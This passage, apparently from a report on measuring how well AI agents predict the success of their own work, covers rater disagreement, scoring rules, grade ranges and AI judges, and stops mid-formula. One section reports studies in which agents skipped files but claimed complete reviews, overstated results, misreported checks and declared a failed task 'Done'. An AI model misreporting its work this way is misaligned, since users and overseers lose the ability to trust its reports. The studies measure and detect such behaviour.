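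Some benchmarks make scientific discovery checkable. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) uses real experimental data, hides the answers from the agent and has a separate program return pass or fail. It sets the pass marks so that a competent strategy usually passes and simple shortcuts usually fail. On one task, about enzymes that cut DNA or RNA, the reference strategy passed on 26 of 30 divisions of the data, while random selection never passed. An agent using the reference strategy on this task would be overconfident if it predicted a chance of success much higher than 87%.

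Another approach is to label the decisions within a project. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules to generate research situations and the correct choice in each, such as whether the evidence is sufficient. A small model trained on such cases, which gives a probability for every option, chose correctly 89.4% of the time in a new research field. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model without this training, scored 36.4%.

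The labels are clear because the rules define them, but they may not match expert judgment. On the question of whether the evidence is sufficient, which has three possible answers, the trained model scored 100% and DeepSeek scored 34%, about chance. DeepSeek may judge evidence badly, or the rule may be hard to infer without training on it. To find out which, experts would have to label the same cases.

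### Predictions from research agents

No published study seems to have asked research agents for the probability that a whole project will succeed and scored their answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends proper scoring rules for machine-made scientific claims and argues that review by another language model is not enough to establish such claims.

In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent wrote algorithms for finding patterns in DNA. Before testing each change, it had to predict the result as a number, and afterwards it compared its prediction with the actual result. These comparisons didn't lead to better algorithms. The full procedure did worse than repeatedly sampling independent attempts from the same model, and it cost seven to eight times as much.

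Confidence can be unreliable even on short scientific questions with known answers. In *VIALS* (2026), models answered questions about life-science images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Answers rated 4 or 5 were correct at most 30% of the time.

A study of whole projects would be expensive. If about half the projects succeeded, a sample of 100 would still leave the success rate uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Those projects could cost up to $300,000 in model use at the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed, not counting specialist review of the papers.

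## Creative and professional work: predicting how raters will differ

The success of a marketing plan or a short story depends largely on what readers think, and competent readers often disagree. Reviewers of a research paper can sometimes settle a disagreement by running another experiment, but that seldom works for a plan or a story.

### How often professionals agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement for office work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their jobs, and each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from an AI model and a human professional, then chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

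Experts who judged the same work agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 71% includes partial credit for cases where only one expert called a tie. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

Vague instructions probably explain only a small part of the disagreement, because the graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. The graders considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert who cares most about presentation and one who checks the calculations first could therefore reach different verdicts on the same slides.

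Experts agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as models approach human quality, and rise again if they clearly surpass it. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have replaced it, so the 71% agreement rate may not hold for current agents.

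Graders can differ even more when each one chooses the criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) asked three people experienced in grading business-school cases to each write a scoring list and then grade the same ten AI-written answers. Only 47% of the pairs of scores were within 10 percentage points of each other, and one answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

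The graders' lists had about eleven criteria on average, and two lists for the same question typically differed in length by three or four. The graders later compared their own lists with automatically generated ones, and in 96% of cases they judged the two closely aligned or different but still valid. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from reasonable differences over what a good answer should contain. Agreeing on one list beforehand would remove this source of disagreement, but graders could still differ over whether an answer meets a criterion. Ten answers are too few to estimate how common a gap as wide as 0% to 100% is.

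### Stories, readers and AI judges

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares readers' opinions of short stories with an AI judge's. People from a Reddit writing forum wrote 100 of the stories, and five recent models wrote another 100. The readers and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them.

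| Average score out of 5 | Readers: human-written | Readers: AI-written | AI judge: human-written | AI judge: AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The judge gave the AI-written stories higher average scores on all eleven qualities. Readers saw little difference between the two sets, although they rated the AI-written stories somewhat higher for authenticity and detail.

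The judge gave every AI-written story a 5 for creativity. If an evaluator counted 4 or more as success, all of these stories would succeed, and a writing agent that predicted 95% each time would look slightly underconfident. The scores also couldn't show which stories readers had found more creative.

On the human-written stories, the judge's scores had a rank correlation with the readers' scores of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations are low partly because each story had only about two human ratings, and averages that noisy would lower the correlation for any judge. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, so a stronger model might do better.

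AI judges do not always favour AI-written stories. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge gave human-written narratives an average of 2.69 out of 5 and AI-written ones 2.02. But the dataset counted every human-written narrative as creative and every AI-written one as uncreative, so a judge that simply preferred human writing would have seemed accurate. Six graduate students checked the labels on a sample of pairs from this dataset and two others, and chose the example labelled creative 73% of the time.

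The same AI judge could also give different verdicts on the same item. Lu and colleagues found that repeated judgments were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time. Any preference that a judge has and readers don't share introduces error into the labels.

A writing model's certainty about its next word can't replace these judgments either, because a model could be very sure of every word in a story that readers dislike. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared sentences from professional short stories with the sentences that models wrote in their place. By one measure, the professionals' sentences were two to four times as hard for a model to predict as its own. Less predictable writing also tended to get higher quality scores, up to a point, but Tutone and colleagues found a weak tendency for readers to prefer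 more predictable stories.

### Whose verdict counts as success?

Suppose an agent writes a series of reports, and seven of ten raters would accept each one. The agent gives every report a 95% chance of success. Whether it is overconfident depends on who decides:

| Who decides | Success rate | Overconfidence of a 95% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of all ten raters | 100% | −5 points |
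| The majority of three raters drawn at random | 82% | 13 points |
| One rater drawn at random | 70% | 25 points |
| Two raters drawn at random, who must both accept | 47% | 48 points |
| All ten raters, who must all accept | 0% | 95 points |

For the same work and the same predictions, the agent is underconfident by 5 points when a majority vote of raters determines success, but overconfident by 25 points when a single randomly chosen rater does.

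A success prediction for this sort of work therefore needs to specify the rater, or the group of raters and the rule for combining their verdicts. The right choice depends on how people will use the work. A majority vote makes sense for a committee that decides by majority. A writer who sends a story to one unknown editor needs the probability that a randomly chosen rater would approve of it. For a report written for a particular client, the prediction should be about that client's verdict, and an agent that knows the client may be able to predict it much better than 70%.

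The majority vote of three raters can mislead an evaluator who treats it as the correct answer. In this example, another three raters would reach a different verdict on many of the reports. Adding raters would bring the measured success rate closer to 100%, even though each rater's standards would stay the same.

### The limit that disagreement sets

Disagreement among raters also limits how accurate any prediction can be. Let $q$ be the share of raters who would accept a particular deliverable. Two independently chosen raters agree if both accept it or both reject it, which has a probability of

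$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 1 - 2q(1-q)$$

Averaging over all the deliverables, with a bar for the average, gives the raters' agreement rate $A$:

$$A = 1 - 2\,\overline{q(1-q)}$$

Now suppose that an agent predicts $c$ and one random rater decides. As with the rain forecasts, the expected Brier score is $q(1-q) + (c-q)^2$. The second part is zero if the agent predicts exactly the share who would accept. The first part remains however good the prediction is, so the lowest possible expected score over all the deliverables is

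$$\overline{q(1-q)} = \frac{1-A}{2}$$

If raters agree 71% of the time on a yes-or-no verdict, no forecast can have an expected Brier score below 0.145. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, so even a perfect forecaster could improve on that by only about 0.105.

In the example with ten raters, the agent's expected Brier score is 0.2725 when one randomly chosen rater decides. Disagreement among the raters accounts for 0.21 of this, and the agent's error accounts for the other 0.0625. Against the majority vote, the same predictions would score 0.0025, which looks almost perfect.

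An agent can score close to the limit without being able to tell good work from bad. Suppose each deliverable would be acceptable to 82% of raters. Two raters would then agree about 71% of the time, and an agent that always predicts 82% would reach the limit with an AUROC of only 0.5. Now suppose each deliverable in one half would be acceptable to 82% of raters, and each in the other half to only 18%. The agreement rate is the same, but an agent that knows which half each deliverable belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.82, short of 1 because raters disagree.

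The limit applies only if the agent doesn't know which rater will decide. Suppose seven of the ten raters are engineers who accept every report, and three are designers who reject every one. Without knowing who will judge a report, the agent can't get an expected score below 0.21. If it knows that an engineer will judge, it can predict 100% and be right every time. An average of 70% can therefore combine two groups whose verdicts are each easy to predict.

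### Applying the limit to GDPval

GDPval's 71% can't be used directly in this formula, because the experts could also call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work was better. They calculated the agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so if one preferred the model's work and the other called a tie, their agreement was 0.5.

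To get a yes-or-no verdict, an evaluator has to decide whether a tie counts as success. It does if the question is whether the model's work is at least as good as the human's, but not if the question is whether it is better. This table compares GDPval's measure with agreement on each question:

| The two experts' verdicts on the model's work | GDPval agreement | Agreement on "better" | Agreement on "at least as good" |
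|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better and tie | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tie and worse | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Better and worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, GDPval's figure is the average of the last two columns. Putting the unrounded agreement rate, 70.8%, into the formula gives 0.146, the average of the Brier limits for the two questions. The limit could be 0.12 for "better" and 0.17 for "at least as good", or the other way round. To find either limit, an evaluator would need the agreement rate for that question alone.

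The limit also differs between agents, because experts agreed less about the stronger agents' work. A strong agent could therefore have a worse Brier score than a weak one even if both predicted the experts' verdicts as well as possible. Comparing each agent with its own limit would avoid this problem.

### Comparing predictions with the raters' votes

Baan and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop measuring calibration against the majority verdict when people genuinely disagree. In the dataset they used, 100 people read each of about 1,500 pairs of sentences and said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The dataset's creators had chosen pairs that divided earlier raters.

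RoBERTa, a language model trained for this task, had an ECE of 0.14 against the majority, compared with 0.25 for predictions that matched the vote shares exactly. An evaluator who relied on ECE would therefore have preferred RoBERTa to the exact vote shares. The exact shares scored worse because they gave the most popular answer a probability of about 75% on average, although that answer matched the majority verdict every time.

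Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a prediction with the votes on each item:

- Distribution error (DistCE) is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares for each possible verdict. If raters can only accept or reject, it equals the distance between $c$ and $q$.
- Entropy error (EntCE) compares how evenly the prediction and the votes are split. It is negative when the prediction is more certain than the raters are as a group.
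- The ranking score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the prediction puts the verdicts in the same order of popularity as the raters do.

For a report that 70% of raters would accept, the measures work out as follows:

| Predicted chance of acceptance | Distribution error | Entropy error, in bits | Same order as the raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | −0.59 | Yes |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
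| 60% | 0.10 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0 | No |

The last row shows why entropy error isn't enough by itself. A prediction of 30% is as evenly split as the votes but favours the wrong verdict. Distribution error detects this mistake and also measures the size of the other mistakes.

These measures can show when recalibration has achieved less than it seems to. Baan and colleagues recalibrated RoBERTa with temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction reduced the worst errors but moved some predictions away from vote shares they had matched.

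To see what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues twice estimated each item's vote shares from 20 of its 100 votes. The two sets of estimates had almost the same pattern of errors. RoBERTa's errors were much larger, even after temperature scaling.

The main drawback is the number of ratings required. If the true share is 70% and ten raters judge the report, a prediction of exactly 70% will appear to be wrong by about 11 percentage points on average because of chance in who was asked. With one rating per item, the expected distribution error is higher for the correct prediction of 70% (0.42) than for a prediction of 100% (0.30). Collecting enough ratings for each report would be very expensive if each verdict took more than an hour, as in GDPval.

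### Scoring against one random rater

Tao and colleagues keep ECE but replace the majority vote with the verdict of one randomly chosen rater for each item, then average ECE over 100 such draws. Predictions that match the exact vote shares are perfectly calibrated under this rule, so Baan and colleagues' main objection no longer applies. The result also matches what a user experiences when one person judges the work.

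ECE can still miss errors that would show up if each prediction were compared with that item's votes. Suppose an agent predicts 70% for every report. Half of the reports are acceptable to all raters, and the other half to 40% of them. The average acceptance rate is 70%, so the agent is perfectly calibrated for a random rater, but its distribution error is 0.30 on every report.

Tao and colleagues used a simulation to show how recalibration to majority votes can go wrong. They generated three groups of points for a small neural network to classify. Raters agreed completely about the two outer groups, but in the middle group 70% chose one label and 30% another. The majority label for the middle group was therefore always the same, and the network learned from the majority labels. Tao and colleagues then tried three standard ways of recalibrating it to those labels:

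| | ECE against majority votes | ECE against a random rater |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods improved calibration against the majority votes but worsened it against individual raters. In the middle group, only 70% of raters agreed with the majority label, but scoring against that label made a prediction close to 100% look correct. If the three groups were the same size, complete confidence in every prediction would produce an error of 10% against a random rater, which is close to the error of all three methods.

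The results on real ratings were less extreme. Tao and colleagues tested an image classifier on pictures that about 51 people had each labelled, and a language model on sentence pairs from the dataset that Baan and colleagues used. The table shows ECE against a random rater:

| What the correction used | Images | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Majority votes | 4.29% | 10.55% |
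| All the raters' vote shares | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| One random rating per item | 1.53% | 2.82% |
| Majority votes, softened | 1.57% | 4.16% |

Recalibrating to majority votes helped on both datasets, even when predictions were judged against a random rater. A very overconfident model's predictions can be so far above both targets that moving them towards the majority votes also brings them closer to the raters' shares. The same may be true of agents that predict 90% and succeed much less often. Recalibrating to majority votes is more likely to cause the harm seen in the simulation when predictions are already near the raters' shares.

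Tao and colleagues found that fitting the correction to one rating per item worked about as well as fitting it to all the ratings. They used a strictly proper score, so predicting the raters' true share gives the best average score even when each prediction is scored against one random verdict. The noise in individual verdicts averages out over many items. A more flexible correction fitted to the full vote shares, which they call Dirichlet-Soft, gave the best overall results.

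The last method in the table needs only majority votes. It softens each vote by moving some of the probability to the other labels. The amount moved depends on how much probability the model gives those labels on average. This is risky for an overconfident agent, which gives them too little. For the agent that predicts 95% when 70% of raters would accept, the softened target would be 97.5%, so the correction would raise its prediction instead of lowering it.

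### A procedure for agents

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which give a probability for each of a few fixed labels. Neither Baan and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues asked an agent how many people would accept its own report. An agent's stated confidence may be harder to correct, especially as models tend to be more confident in answers that appear to be their own. The arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no verdict, however, and it suggests the following procedure:

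1. Before the agent starts, the evaluator describes the group of raters and the decision they will make, for example "tax accountants with at least four years' experience, deciding whether to send this report to a client without changes".
2. The agent predicts what share of that group would accept its work. This is the same number as the chance that a randomly chosen member would accept it.
3. The evaluator assigns a random rater to each deliverable. The raters do not see the agent's prediction or each other's verdicts. If one person judges everything, the results apply only to that person.
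4. The evaluator keeps each verdict separate and calculates overconfidence, the Brier score and ECE from them, without taking a vote.
5. A second random rater judges some of the deliverables, so that the evaluator can estimate the agreement rate and the limit it sets.
6. The evaluator fits any correction on one set of deliverables and tests it on another.

Suppose an agent writes 200 tax reports and predicts a 90% chance of acceptance for each. A randomly chosen accountant judges each report, and the accountants accept 130, or 65%. The agent is overconfident by 25 percentage points, and its Brier score is 0.29. A second accountant judges 60 of the reports and agrees with the first on 45, or 75%. The lowest Brier score the agent could expect is therefore estimated at 0.125, half the disagreement rate.

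The agent's Brier score is 0.165 above the limit. Overconfidence accounts for 0.0625 of this, the square of 0.25. The other 0.1025 comes from predicting the same figure for reports that differed greatly in how many accountants would accept them. Recalibration can remove only the part due to overconfidence. If the agent predicted 65% every time, its score would fall to about 0.23. To get closer to 0.125, it would have to learn which reports accountants prefer.

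The second verdicts also give a direct estimate of how far the predictions are from the raters' true shares, without ten or a hundred ratings per report. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two independent verdicts on the same report, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, then

$$\text{the expected value of } (c - y_1)(c - y_2) \text{ is } (c - q)^2$$

For a single report, the product is often far from the true value, and it is negative when the raters disagree, so it is useful only as an average over many reports.

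With a fixed number of ratings, judging more reports once each generally gives a more precise success rate than judging fewer reports several times. This favors judging more reports when new ones are easy to obtain. In GDPval, an expert had to write each new task and at least three people had to review it, so getting a second verdict on an existing task might take less work than adding a new task.

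Sample size is a bigger problem for agents than for classifiers. Tao and colleagues had 5,000 images for fitting their corrections. If 100 reports each received one verdict and 70% were accepted, the measured acceptance rate would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. The 60 repeated verdicts in the tax example would leave the limit uncertain by about 0.05 either way. That precision is enough to show that the agent's predictions were poor, but not to reliably separate two agents whose scores were close to the limit.

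## Grades, separate claims and comparisons in place of pass or fail

A rater who can only accept or reject a report has no way to record that most of it was good. Evaluators can avoid this by asking for a different kind of prediction. Suppose an agent writes a report on a company's finances:

| Method | What the agent provides | What the evaluator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted grade | "This report will score 70 out of 100" | The grade that raters give |
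| Separate claims | "I am 95% sure that the revenue figure is right" | A check of each claim |
| Ranking or comparison | "This draft is better than that one" | The raters' preferences |
| Repeated attempts | Ten answers to the same question | Whether the most common answer is right |

### Predicting a grade

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) point out in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* that calibration is well defined for yes-or-no outcomes, but researchers still need similar measures for outcomes on a continuous scale. The simplest approach keeps the formulas for ECE and the Brier score but replaces the yes-or-no label with a score between 0 and 1. ECE then compares average predictions with average scores, and the Brier score becomes the mean squared error of the predicted scores.

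Suppose an agent predicts 0.8 for ten reports that score 0.6 on average, and 0.5 for ten others that score 0.4 on average. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so ECE is 0.15.

The difficulty is that a prediction of 70 can now mean two things. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, note that a single confidence figure for a long answer could be the chance that the whole answer is correct, or the share of it that is correct. Here are two agents that predict 70 out of 100 for every report:

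| | Steady agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | Always 70 | 100 for 70% of reports, 0 for the rest |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.21 |
| Reports with full marks | None | 70% |
| Reports that score at least 60 | All | 70% |

Both agents have an ECE of zero because their scores average the 70 they predicted. But a client who needs a complete report will never get one from the steady agent. An evaluator who counts only full marks as success, and reads the predicted 70 as a probability, would find that agent overconfident by 70 percentage points.

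An agent can avoid the ambiguity by predicting a range. About 80% of the ranges it gives with 80% confidence should contain the final score. The steady agent can give a narrow range around 70, but the all-or-nothing agent has to give 0 to 100, because any narrower range would miss at least 30% of its scores. This fits the general aim that *CLUE* (2025) describes for continuous outcomes, that a model should express more uncertainty where its errors are likely to be larger.

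An evaluator can check an agent's 80% ranges by counting how many contain the score. If 31 of 50 do, coverage is 62% and the ranges are too narrow. In a sample of 50, chance alone would seldom move coverage more than 11 points from 80%.

Ranges can have correct coverage and still be useless. An agent could give 0 to 100 for four reports out of five and a range that is certain to miss for the fifth. Its coverage would be 80%, but nobody would learn anything about the reports. Statisticians therefore use an interval score, where lower is better, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For 80% ranges, the penalty is ten times the distance between the report's score and the nearest end of the range. If a report scores 50, a range of 55 to 85 has an interval score of 30 + 50 = 80, while the wider but correct range of 40 to 90 has an interval score of 50.

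A range also can't show that the all-or-nothing agent never scores 50. For that, the agent has to give a probability for each grade, an approach that Huang and colleagues introduced for long answers. In one version, the model grades its own answer many times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the share of times it gives each grade becomes its predicted probability of that grade. They calculate ECE separately for every grade, then average the results, giving more weight to grades that occur more often. Here is an example with three grades, in which an agent makes the same prediction for all of its reports:

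| Grade | Predicted probability | Actual share of reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 10% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Partly successful | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Fully successful | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |

The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.22. This measure ignores the distance between grades, so mistaking a 5 for a 4 counts as much as mistaking it for a 0. Huang and colleagues therefore also report how closely the average predicted grade follows the actual grade across answers.

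They tested five models, including GPT-3.5, on three kinds of long questions and on news summaries. Compared with a simpler form of self-evaluation, repeated self-grading cut the error on the summaries from 78.5% to 15.2%, but raised it from 25.2% to 42.8% on questions whose answers are lists. GPT-4 supplied the "actual" grades for all but the list questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

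Self-grading also measures only how consistently a model grades itself, and more repetition can't fix that. If an agent gives its report top marks ten times out of ten, it is predicting a 100% chance of top marks, regardless of how the raters will grade the report.

### Checking one claim at a time

A grade doesn't show which parts of a report are wrong. Claim-by-claim calibration splits the text into single-fact statements, gets a confidence for each one, and compares that confidence with whether the statement is true. The score for the whole text is the share of statements that are true.

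Good calibration for whole reports can hide poor calibration for individual claims. Suppose a report makes ten claims, and the agent gives 90% to five false ones and 10% to five true ones. Its average confidence is 50% and half the claims are true, so the predicted grade is exactly right even though the confidence for each claim is off by 90 points.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found a milder form of this in open models that wrote biographies and other factual answers. GPT-4o divided the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. In one test, Mistral-7B judged whether each claim in its biographies was true. Its ECE was 8.3% for whole biographies but 24.8% for individual claims.

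Claims about an agent's own work can be easier to check, because the agent's log records what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, review sets of files and report any problems. They hid between one and four defects in each set. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An AI judge then compared each final report with the list of files that the agent had read:

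| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Hidden defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

When agents skipped files, 80.4% of their reports were misleading, either because they claimed a complete review or because they didn't mention the skipped files. Among the twelve tested, the rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even if every agent that read all the files claimed a complete review, only 47% of those claims (366 of 775) would be true.

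The agents that admitted skipping files described their work accurately, but they missed more defects than any other group. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since admissions were more common in a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were harder to find. Even the agents that read something from every file missed about a third of the defects. An accurate report of an incomplete review still helps a user, who then knows that someone needs to check the rest.

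These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they mostly used Claude Opus while designing them. They also didn't ask the agents for probabilities, so the study measures whether claims were true, not whether agents were calibrated.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They classified 339 false or unsupported claims, some of which belong to more than one category:

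- 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.
- 13.3% misreported what the agent had done or observed, such as the result of a check.
- 12.4% gave an incorrect or unsupported technical explanation.
- 8.3% credited work or information to the wrong source, part of the software or version.

All of these claims came from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the fault. Developers can easily notice that a program still doesn't work but may never check an explanation, so claims that overstated success could make up a smaller share of all faulty claims. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one faulty claim.

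Yang and colleagues also built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the log. It found 87% of the faulty claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for faulty claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

These figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in the test were faulty. If the faults were scattered at random, well over half of the reports would contain at least one, so the faults must be concentrated in some reports. An evaluator therefore learns less about calibration from twenty claims in one report than from twenty claims in different reports.

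### Why true claims don't add up to good work

In one conversation that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change that a project's owners review before accepting. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had done all three steps, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed and the task had failed.

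An agent can also do the work correctly but report it falsely. Another agent correctly added four items to a list of six, then reported that there were 14 instead of 10.

An average over claims also treats them all as equally important. A financial report with 19 correct background facts and one wrong profit figure is 95% accurate, but it could lead a client to a bad investment. An agent could raise its average further by adding safe statements, such as the date of the company's annual meeting. Before the agent starts, evaluators can limit this by listing the claims a good report must establish and giving the important ones more weight. They would still need raters to judge whether the report is clear, original or persuasive.

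### Ranking attempts without a pass mark

Sometimes a user only needs to know which attempts are better. Rank-calibration, from Huang, Li and colleagues' *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024), tests whether attempts with higher confidence get better results on average. They wanted to avoid choosing a pass mark, because that choice can determine which measure of confidence looks best. When GPT-3.5 answered trivia questions, the probability it assigned to its own answer was a worse guide than other measures if the pass mark was below 0.2, but the best guide if it was above 0.8.

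To calculate the rank-calibration error, an evaluator sorts the attempts by confidence into groups of equal size. For each group, the evaluator finds the share of other groups whose confidence is at least as high and the share whose average score is at least as high, then takes the difference between the two:

| Average confidence | Average score | Other groups with at least this confidence | Other groups with at least this score | Difference |
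|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 55 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 80% | 50 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 90% | 75 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The error is the average difference, 0.17. It comes from the two middle groups, whose scores are in the wrong order.

The result would be the same if the agent's confidences were 96%, 97%, 98% and 99%. A low rank-calibration error therefore doesn't mean that the stated probabilities are accurate. It also doesn't show that confidence is very useful for ranking, because groups with average scores of 60, 61, 62 and 63 would give an error of zero even though they hardly differ.

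If predictions are in the right order and the outcomes are pass or fail, recalibration can correct the predicted values. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) gives an example with a model that finds the part of an image that a phrase describes. But recalibration needs labels, so ranking only postpones the need for them.

With only a ranking and no probabilities, a user can decide which attempts to check first but not how many to check. Suppose checking a report costs $50 and always reveals a failure, while an undetected failure costs $500. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 10%. A ranking can't show whether every report is above that threshold or none is, because even the report ranked most likely to succeed may be very likely to fail.

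### Predicting which of two attempts raters will prefer

Raters may find it easier to choose between two drafts than to grade each one. The agent predicts the chance that a randomly chosen rater will prefer draft A, and the rater's choice is the label. Evaluators can then compute ECE and the Brier score as usual. If an agent gives its favored draft an 80% chance in each of 100 pairs and raters choose that draft in 62, the agent is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Evaluators should vary which draft raters see first, because the order can affect their choice.

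Good predictions about preferences still reveal nothing about whether either draft is acceptable. A common way to turn preferences into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, makes this clear. If the drafts have quality scores $a$ and $b$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

The chance that raters prefer draft A depends only on the difference between the two drafts' scores. It is 73% when A scores 1 and B scores 0, and also when A scores 5 and B scores 4, so it doesn't show whether the drafts are terrible or excellent.

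Comparing each draft with a fixed standard solves part of this problem. GDPval compared models' work with a professional's, so a preference for the model's work is also some evidence of its quality. The standard has to be good enough for the purpose, because a report can be better than a poor one and still be unacceptable.

### Agreement among repeated attempts

Researchers can also estimate an agent's confidence from how often it repeats an answer, without asking it to state a number. If it gives the same answer to a question six times out of ten, its confidence in that answer is taken to be 60%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method Sem-ECE in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They collected 50 answers to each question and had GPT-5.4 group those with the same meaning. They used the share of answers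 in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with whether that group's answer was correct.

Using the same attempts to choose the most common answer and measure its share makes the confidence too high. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. In ten attempts, the more common answer has an average share of about 62%, although the model's true chance of giving it is 50%. To remove this excess, Wang and colleagues also chose the answer from 25 attempts and measured its share in another 25.

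They tested five commercial models on three sets of questions. The version with separate attempts had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the models' stated confidence did best in the other three. Here are the results for two of the models:

| | GPT-5.4 on expert-level questions | Claude Opus 4.6 on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 10.1% | 48.2% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.680 | 0.203 |
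| ECE of agreement, same attempts | 0.470 | 0.353 |
| ECE of agreement, separate attempts | 0.452 | 0.345 |

For GPT, agreement among answers was a more accurate estimate of success than stated confidence, but it was still far off. Claude's most common answer made up 83.5% of its answers on average, yet fewer than half of these most common answers were correct. Claude's stated confidence was closer to its success rate than agreement was.

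Agreement measures how consistently an agent gives an answer, but an agent can make the same mistake every time. If it misreads "profit" as "revenue" in all ten attempts, its wrong answer gets a confidence of 100%, and further attempts with the same misreading would not lower it. An evaluator can measure agreement without knowing the right answer, but needs correctness labels to calculate ECE.

Low agreement can also be misleading. Flores and colleagues note that a model may spread its probability across several good answers, so even when it is confident, its most likely answer can have a low probability. When a model's output probabilities are available, they suggest using the ratio between the probability of the most likely answer and that of a lower-ranked one. With BART, a small language model, this ratio had a rank correlation with quality of 0.65 on German-to-English translation, compared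 with 0.51 for the best earlier measure. On one set of news summaries, however, its correlation was only 0.10, while an earlier measure reached 0.30.

The problem is greater for creative work, because ten excellent stories from the same prompt may have different characters, plots and endings, so there is no most common answer to count. An evaluator could count how many of the stories raters would accept, but that requires the judgments that agreement among attempts was supposed to replace. Repeated attempts are also expensive for long projects. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for each research project, so ten attempts could cost $30,000.

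## Using an AI judge to decide success

Most of the methods described so far need someone to decide whether the work was good. Expert raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an AI judge instead. The formulas stay the same, but they now measure calibration to the judge's verdicts. An agent that predicts a 70% chance of success is calibrated to the judge if the judge passes 70 of every 100 such attempts, even if people would pass only 50.

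Let $\bar c$ be the agent's mean prediction, $p'$ the judge's pass rate and $p$ the true success rate. Then

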